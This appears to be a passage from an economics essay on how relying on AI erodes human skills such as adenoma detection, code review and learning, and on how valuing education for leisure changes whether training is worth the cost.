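If doctors become worse at finding adenomas without AI, patients are worse off only when AI is unavailable or wrong. Suppose the Polish doctors found adenomas in 32% of patients when they used AI. A clinic would find more adenomas than it did before AI if its doctors used AI in more than five of every eight colonoscopies. If they used it in fewer, their loss of skill would outweigh the benefit of AI. The 32% is an assumption, but the same calculation applies to any skill that people need as a backup.

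Lost skill also lowers output when people have to check what AI produces. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who used AI did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, the skills a person needs to supervise an AI programmer. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, this loss of output shrinks as programs take over more of the thinking, if the programs can replace people at every step.

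Once machines can do a job reliably without people, losing the skill to do it does not reduce economic output, but the people who lose it may still mind. Someone who can no longer write a letter or follow an argument without help has less human capacity, regardless of output. They may also be worse at judging whether a machine's advice suits them or whom to vote for, and national accounts do not measure either effect.

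### Learning for its own sake

People don't learn only to earn more, as neosimbionte objects in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, a reply to Acemoglu and colleagues. This objection changes their result. If people did a fixed amount of learning whatever the reward, that learning would keep general knowledge above zero, just as AI's own discoveries do.

Counting what education adds to leisure also changes the calculation for the woman considering a year's training. If the extra pay lasts only five years, the training leaves her $22,700 worse off. But if it also helps her enjoy books, conversation or gardening for the next 40 years, it is worth taking as long as she values that enjoyment at $1,320 a year or more, about $25 a week. If automation lowers the pay she gives up from $40,000 to $10,000, and the course adds nothing to her later pay, enjoyment worth about $580 a year is enough. Lower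 wages therefore make study cheaper for anyone with another income to live on. Ortigueira's version of the Uzawa–Lucas model also includes the effect of education on leisure.

People's current use of free time is less encouraging. The households that Blank and colleagues studied spent more time on leisure sites after adopting ChatGPT, but no more on productive ones. In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, right answers earned no extra pay and wrong ones carried no penalty, yet 61% of the people with AI used it mainly to get answers. But that trial used fractions problems, and people may behave differently with a subject they have chosen.

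The enjoyment also tends to come late. Reading novels in a foreign language is a pleasure only after years of studying grammar, and a teenager who expects no wage from it can't know how much they will value it at fifty. Schools already make children learn things before they can judge their value. Acemoglu and colleagues note that minimum standards, such as the years of training that doctors must complete, also make the amount people learn depend less on the reward, which makes a collapse of knowledge less likely.
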